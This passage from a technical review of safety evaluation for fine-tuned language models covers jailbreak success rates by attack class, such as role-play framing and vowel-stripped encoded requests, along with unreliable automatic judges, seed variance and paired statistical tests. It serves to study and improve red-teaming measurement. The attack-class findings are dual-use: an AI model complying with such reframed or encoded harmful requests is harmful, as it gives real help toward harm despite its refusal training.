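The table's stability column shows the average rank correlation between the components' original order and their order after resampling the prompts. It is lowest for Gemma with SFT and ORPO, probably because components with nearly equal effects easily change places. The strongest components in the other seven models stayed among the top five in at least 95% of resamples, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain those results. But Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the training seed, and their labels were not fully repeatable. When they ran the Gemma ORPO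 model twice with the same settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

The models also differed in which attacks worked on them. StrongREJECT has 60 prompts in each of seven classes. Llama trained with SFT complied with 65% of role-play attacks and 56.7% of those that told it to begin with a cheerful agreement, but with only about 20% to 30% in several other classes. Qwen resisted such framing better but was weaker against encoded requests, such as text with the vowels removed. After ORPO, it still complied with 11 of the 60 requests without vowels (18.3%). These made up most of its roughly 16 successful attacks across all classes, so its overall ASR of 3.8% understates its weakness to this kind of attack. With 60 prompts, the 95% interval for the 18.3% figure runs from about 11% to 30%, and Nguyen and colleagues call the results by class preliminary.

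They infer that the components explain the weaknesses. In their account, SFT relies on attention heads that react to particular words, so reframing a request bypasses them. The Gemma results do not fit this explanation well. Refusal was spread over many components after both SFT and ORPO, but the SFT model complied with 31.0% of the StrongREJECT attacks and the ORPO model with none. Qwen's weakness against encoded requests was already present in the base model, where the ASR was over 70%, so the training methods may simply have failed to remove it.

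One could test this directly by changing the relevant components and checking whether the weakness changes too. Nguyen and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal by altering single attention heads. In Llama, this made the model repeat the question or a single word, so they could not measure its ASR reliably. In Gemma trained with SFT, the ASR hardly changed.

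## Whether a measured difference between fine-tuned models is real

Suppose one fine-tuned version of a model complies with 8% of harmful requests and another with 12%. Before concluding that the second version is less safe, a tester needs to know how much the gap could change if someone repeated the comparison, since five things could differ.

| Source of variation | What could differ | How to measure its effect |
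|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which requests are in the test set | Compare results across prompts |
| Answers | The random choice of tokens | Collect several answers per prompt |
| Training seed | The order of the training examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices | Train several times on the same data |
| Judge | Which answers count as compliance | Use several judges and check them by hand |
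| Benchmark | The kinds of request and the definition of harm | Use several benchmarks |

### Variation among 150 fine-tuned checkpoints

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured how much safety scores change for reasons that should not matter. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on 14,624 harmless examples from either Alpaca or Dolly. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, after each of five passes through the data. Further runs on Llama's own answers brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They tested each checkpoint on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, and a fine-tuned Mistral model judged whether each answer fulfilled the request.

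When each model was tested five times at temperature 0.7, the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. A fine-tuned Llama refused to insult Asian students in one answer and wrote xenophobic abuse in another.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly made the model substantially more harmful with every training seed, so the finding that harmless data can weaken refusals does not depend on a particular seed. The size of the effect is less certain. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of requests across the five seeds.

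Fraser and colleagues attribute this range to the seed, but it appears to come from the tests at temperature 0.7, where the answers also vary randomly. Every version received the same 440 prompts, so random variation in the answers alone would give each score a standard deviation of at most √(0.775 × 0.225 / 440), or 2.0 percentage points. At that maximum, the highest and lowest of five scores would typically be 4.6 points apart, about half of the observed 9. The seed therefore probably contributed, but this was the widest range among many settings, so it may be partly luck.

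A single training run could also have led to a wrong conclusion about temperature. Averaged over seeds, the fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped, so a researcher with one seed might have found the opposite.

Some differences were clearly larger than this variation. Fine-tuning Llama on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions raised its harmfulness far less than fine-tuning it on the original answers. The training procedure was the same, so most of the increase seems to come from the content or style of the original answers.

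### Incoherent answers and conflicting benchmarks

A year later, some of the same researchers argued in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) that studies should fine-tune models for a skill they can measure. Otherwise, they argue, the learning rate and training length are arbitrary, and so is the resulting change in safety. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five datasets, four of which had answers a program could check. They then tested the models on 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks.

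Two of the datasets, ARC and BoolQ, teach a model to reply with a single letter or with "true" or "false". Some models then answered harmful requests in the same way. For example, a version of Llama 3.1 8B replied only "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder. The judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled this answer unsafe even though it gave no help.

Incoherent answers and unreliable judging can make a model look much more dangerous than it is. The version of Qwen3 4B that scored best on ARC had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, compared with 27.0% for the original model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues traced large swings like this to those two problems. They recommend reporting the perplexity of the answers with every safety score, since high perplexity can reveal incoherent text. Reading a few dozen answers would also have exposed the problem.

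The choice of benchmark can reverse a result. After training on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was clearly less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests with plainly harmful aims. Llama Guard judged both tests, so the reversal is not due to a difference in judges.

Measures of compliance and harmfulness can also move in opposite directions. For Llama 3.2 1B, the harmfulness rate from Llama Guard often fell between the first and fifth passes through the data, while the compliance rate from SORRY-Bench's own judge rose. Both can be correct if the model answers more requests but fewer of its responses are harmful.

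This may help explain why the two studies disagree about longer training. Fraser and colleagues measured compliance and found that it stayed level or rose with more passes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly measured harmfulness and found that it usually rose at first and then fell. But they also used different training tasks and a learning rate ten times higher, so the choice of measure may not be the main cause.

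### How judges can change the result

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automatic judges the same 1,040 answers from two models under an attack that adds an optimised string of characters. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand. The table shows the attack success rates from that researcher and two of the judges.

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
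|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier makes Llama 3 look safer because it missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on the model, mostly requests for fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation makes Llama 3 look less safe because it wrongly flagged 34 of the model's answers, nearly all of them refusals that mentioned subjects such as bombs. On the other six judges, the two models score within a point of each other.

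All eight judges agreed on 928 of the answers. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human labeller counted as successful attacks, so the judges disagreed most about the answers that determine the ASR. The hand labels come from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

Using one judge for both models removes some of the error. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same for both models. Suppose the judge catches a share h of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. Then

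measured difference = (h − f) × true difference.

If the judge flags unsafe answers more often than safe ones, the measured difference has the right sign but is too small. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 4.6. The rates cannot apply to every kind of answer, since the judge flagged only 11.1% of all answers to plainly worded requests. They were measured on human-labelled answers to jailbreak attacks, which are harder to judge.

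Fine-tuning can change a model's style, and the judge's errors may change with it. Suppose two models each give harmful help 10% of the time, and the judge flags all of it. If the judge also flags 2% of one model's safe answers and 8% of the other's, the measured rates of harmful help will be 11.8% and 17.2%, a gap of 5.4 points between equally safe models.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compared two common judges on 5.3 million answers and found model-specific differences of up to 24% between them. The size of the disagreement varied considerably even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

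*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled answers. It reports that a specialised classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and that 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The classifier would therefore overstate the number of harmful answers by a factor of 0.974/0.835, or 1.17. Three general-purpose models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. The weakest would give a count only about 7% of the true number.

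The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four judges' verdicts with human labels on answers from four models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and their accuracy depended on the model and the attack. However, people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, so the judges would probably do better on an ordinary test.

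### Two models that both refuse 90% of prompts

Even with a perfect judge, two models with equal refusal rates can refuse different prompts. Suppose models A and B each respond once to the same 200 harmful prompts. Each refuses 180, but their labels differ on 20 prompts.

| | B refuses | B complies |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 170 | 10 |
| A complies | 10 | 10 |

Each model complies with 20 prompts, but only ten of these are the same. At least three explanations produce this table on average.

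| Explanation | Model A | Model B | Flip rates over ten answers, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models behave identically | Complies half the time on 40 prompts | Complies half the time on the same 40 | 20% and 20% |
| They fail on different prompts | Always complies with 20 prompts | Always complies with 20, ten of them new | 0% and 0% |
| Only A is consistent | Always complies with 20 prompts | Complies half the time on those 20 and on 20 others | 0% and 20% |

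In the first case, fine-tuning has changed nothing, and asking model A the same 200 questions twice would also produce about 20 disagreements. For any model, the expected share of disagreements between two runs is twice the within-prompt variance. In the second case, B may have stopped quoting song lyrics and started giving instructions for weapons. A tester can distinguish the three cases only by collecting more answers to each prompt.

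The 20 disagreements also determine how precise the comparison is. If each prompt scores 1 when only B complies, −1 when only A complies and 0 when they agree, the mean is 0 and the variance is 20/200, or 0.10. The standard error of the difference is √(0.10/200), or 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of −4.4 to +4.4 points. The equal averages are therefore compatible with B being about 4 points safer or less safe than A.

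This is a paired analysis because it compares the two models on each prompt. An unpaired analysis treats the results as if they came from separate sets of prompts, which gives a standard error of √(2 × 0.09/200), or 3.0 points. Pairing lowers the standard error because many of the prompts are difficult for both models.

For single yes-or-no answers, a tester can use the exact McNemar test. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way. A split of 10 to 10 gives a p-value of 1. If the 20 disagreements had split 15 to 5, the compliance rates would have been 12.5% and 7.5%, and the p-value would have been 0.04. An unpaired test of the same rates would give about 0.09, so the conclusion could depend on whether the tester used a paired test.

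### What a standard error over prompts covers

With one answer per prompt, the standard error of 2.2 points covers the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers. It doesn't include variation from the trained weights, the judge or the benchmark. A developer choosing between two finished models can reasonably ignore the training seed, but ignoring it is a serious omission when a researcher claims that one dataset or training method is safer than another, because another training run could give a different result.

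The seed can have a larger effect than the prompts. In Cao and colleagues' study of 138 fine-tuned models, the compliance rates of three LoRA versions trained on the same data spanned a median of 5 points, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 3 points between seeds. The table combines that figure with the variance from the 200-prompt example to estimate the standard error when comparing two training methods.

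| Prompts | Training runs per method | Error from prompts and answers | Error from seeds | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2.2 points | 4.2 points | 4.8 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Using ten times as many prompts with one run per method lowers the total error by only half a point, while using five runs per method with the same number of prompts lowers it by almost two points. More runs actually help slightly more than this, because they also average out some of the randomness in the answers.

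Repeating the training while keeping the prompts fixed has the opposite weakness. As Wang points out, variation between runs or seeds does not include the error from the choice of prompts. The ranges that Fraser and colleagues report across five seeds have this limitation.

Scores computed from a model's activations can also vary with the training seed. Kaplan measured how far fine-tuning moved two models' activations along directions associated with traits such as power-seeking. Choosing different test prompts changed the readings by 1% to 3% of the full shift, but changing the training seed changed some of them by about 20%. An error bar for the Refusal Alignment Score could also be far too narrow if it accounts only for the choice of prompts.

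The judge adds an error that more prompts cannot reduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing had three judges label 141 answers from four commercial models. The choice of judge, together with its interactions with the answer and the judging instructions, accounted for 73% of the variance of the average safety score. In this test and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. The problem is less severe when comparing two models, because a judge that is equally strict with both affects both scores the same way.

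### A design for comparing two models

The comparison should start with a control. Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice that was partly harmful, and compared them with versions trained on correct answers to the same questions. Correct advice alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points. If Kaplan had compared the models only with the original, that drop would also have looked like an effect of the harmful advice.

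When fine-tuned models are compared, everything except the training should stay the same, including the prompts, the chat template, the system prompt and the sampling settings. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable setups, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% without the system prompt. The server can matter too, since Kaplan's measurements of an unchanged model varied by up to 3 points between servers.

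Each prompt needs several answers at the temperature users will experience. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between prompts. Repeated answers are particularly useful in a paired comparison, where both models answer the same prompts, because pairing cancels much of the variation in difficulty and leaves the randomness of the answers as a larger share of the remaining noise. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging over repeated answers together reduce the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

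The tester should also run what Kaplan calls a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero by chance. In Kaplan's main test, 2 of 40 intervals did. A much higher share would mean that the intervals are too narrow.

If the set contains several wordings of each request, their results are not independent. Miller gives a standard error that allows for this:

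SE = (1/n) √(sum over requests of D²),

where n is the total number of prompts. For each prompt, take the difference between the two models' scores and subtract the average difference. D is the sum of these values over all the wordings of one request. Errors that point the same way add up before the squaring, which makes the standard error larger. In Kaplan's study, the correlation between six wordings of a question multiplied the variance by up to three, so 180 prompts were worth as little as 60 independent ones. The McNemar test does not allow for such groups. A tester can instead average the results for each request and run a paired test on those averages.

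A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 6.3 points in the 200-prompt example. Kaplan's 35 harmful requests were enough to reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, so a 9-point fall in one model's refusals could have been due to chance.

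Comparing many versions increases the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. Ten versions form 45 pairs, and if all ten are equally safe, about two pairs will differ significantly at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can correct for this with Holm's method. To count as significant, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails.

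Checking the judge need not take long. In the 200-prompt example, the McNemar result depends only on the 20 prompts where the two models got different labels, so a person can read all 40 answers to them. The judge may also have given two different answers the same label by mistake, so the person should read a random sample of the rest. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand when a new attack or defence might change how a model writes. Using several judges also helps. In Messing's safety test, three judges with three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge with one version.

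Models that reason before answering should be tested with reasoning on and off. Qwen3.5 9B was fine-tuned on a training set in which three quarters of the medical advice was harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to harmful requests got the same average safety rating as the control's, but with reasoning off they averaged 1.43 points lower on a seven-point scale.

### What to report beside the average

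A tester should report the flip rate and the between-prompt spread. If s is the share of a prompt's K answers that comply, the two parts of the variance split are approximately

within prompts = K/(K − 1) × mean of s(1 − s)

between prompts = variance of s − (within prompts)/K.

The square root of the second figure is the between-prompt standard deviation, which can differ between two models that both refuse 90% of the time. On a set of 200 prompts, it is 0.30 for a model that always complies with 20 prompts and always refuses the rest, and 0.20 for a model that complies half the time with 40 prompts and always refuses the rest.

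The change in a single category can differ from the change in the average. Maple and colleagues tested eight open models on 11 categories of harmful request, first in plain wording and then under jailbreak attacks. The overall rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. For violent crimes, it rose from 1.6% to 16.7%, while for sexual content it fell from 20.3% to 17.7%.

The worst category needs its own error bar because small categories produce extreme results by chance. The benchmark has 24 prompts per category. If a model complied with 10% of requests in every category, it would have a 62% chance of showing a rate of at least 21% in at least one of the 11 categories. A tester who finds a bad category should confirm the result with new prompts.

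The tester should also run the paired comparison on benign requests to check that a safer version has not simply become more reluctant to answer.

Published work often leaves out these figures. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on testing models with attacks and found that 66 reported an attack success rate but only three measured whether the model remained useful. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found that none separated the variance due to prompt wording, temperature and their interactions. Beyer and colleagues found that few studies of defences thoroughly measured refusals of benign requests.
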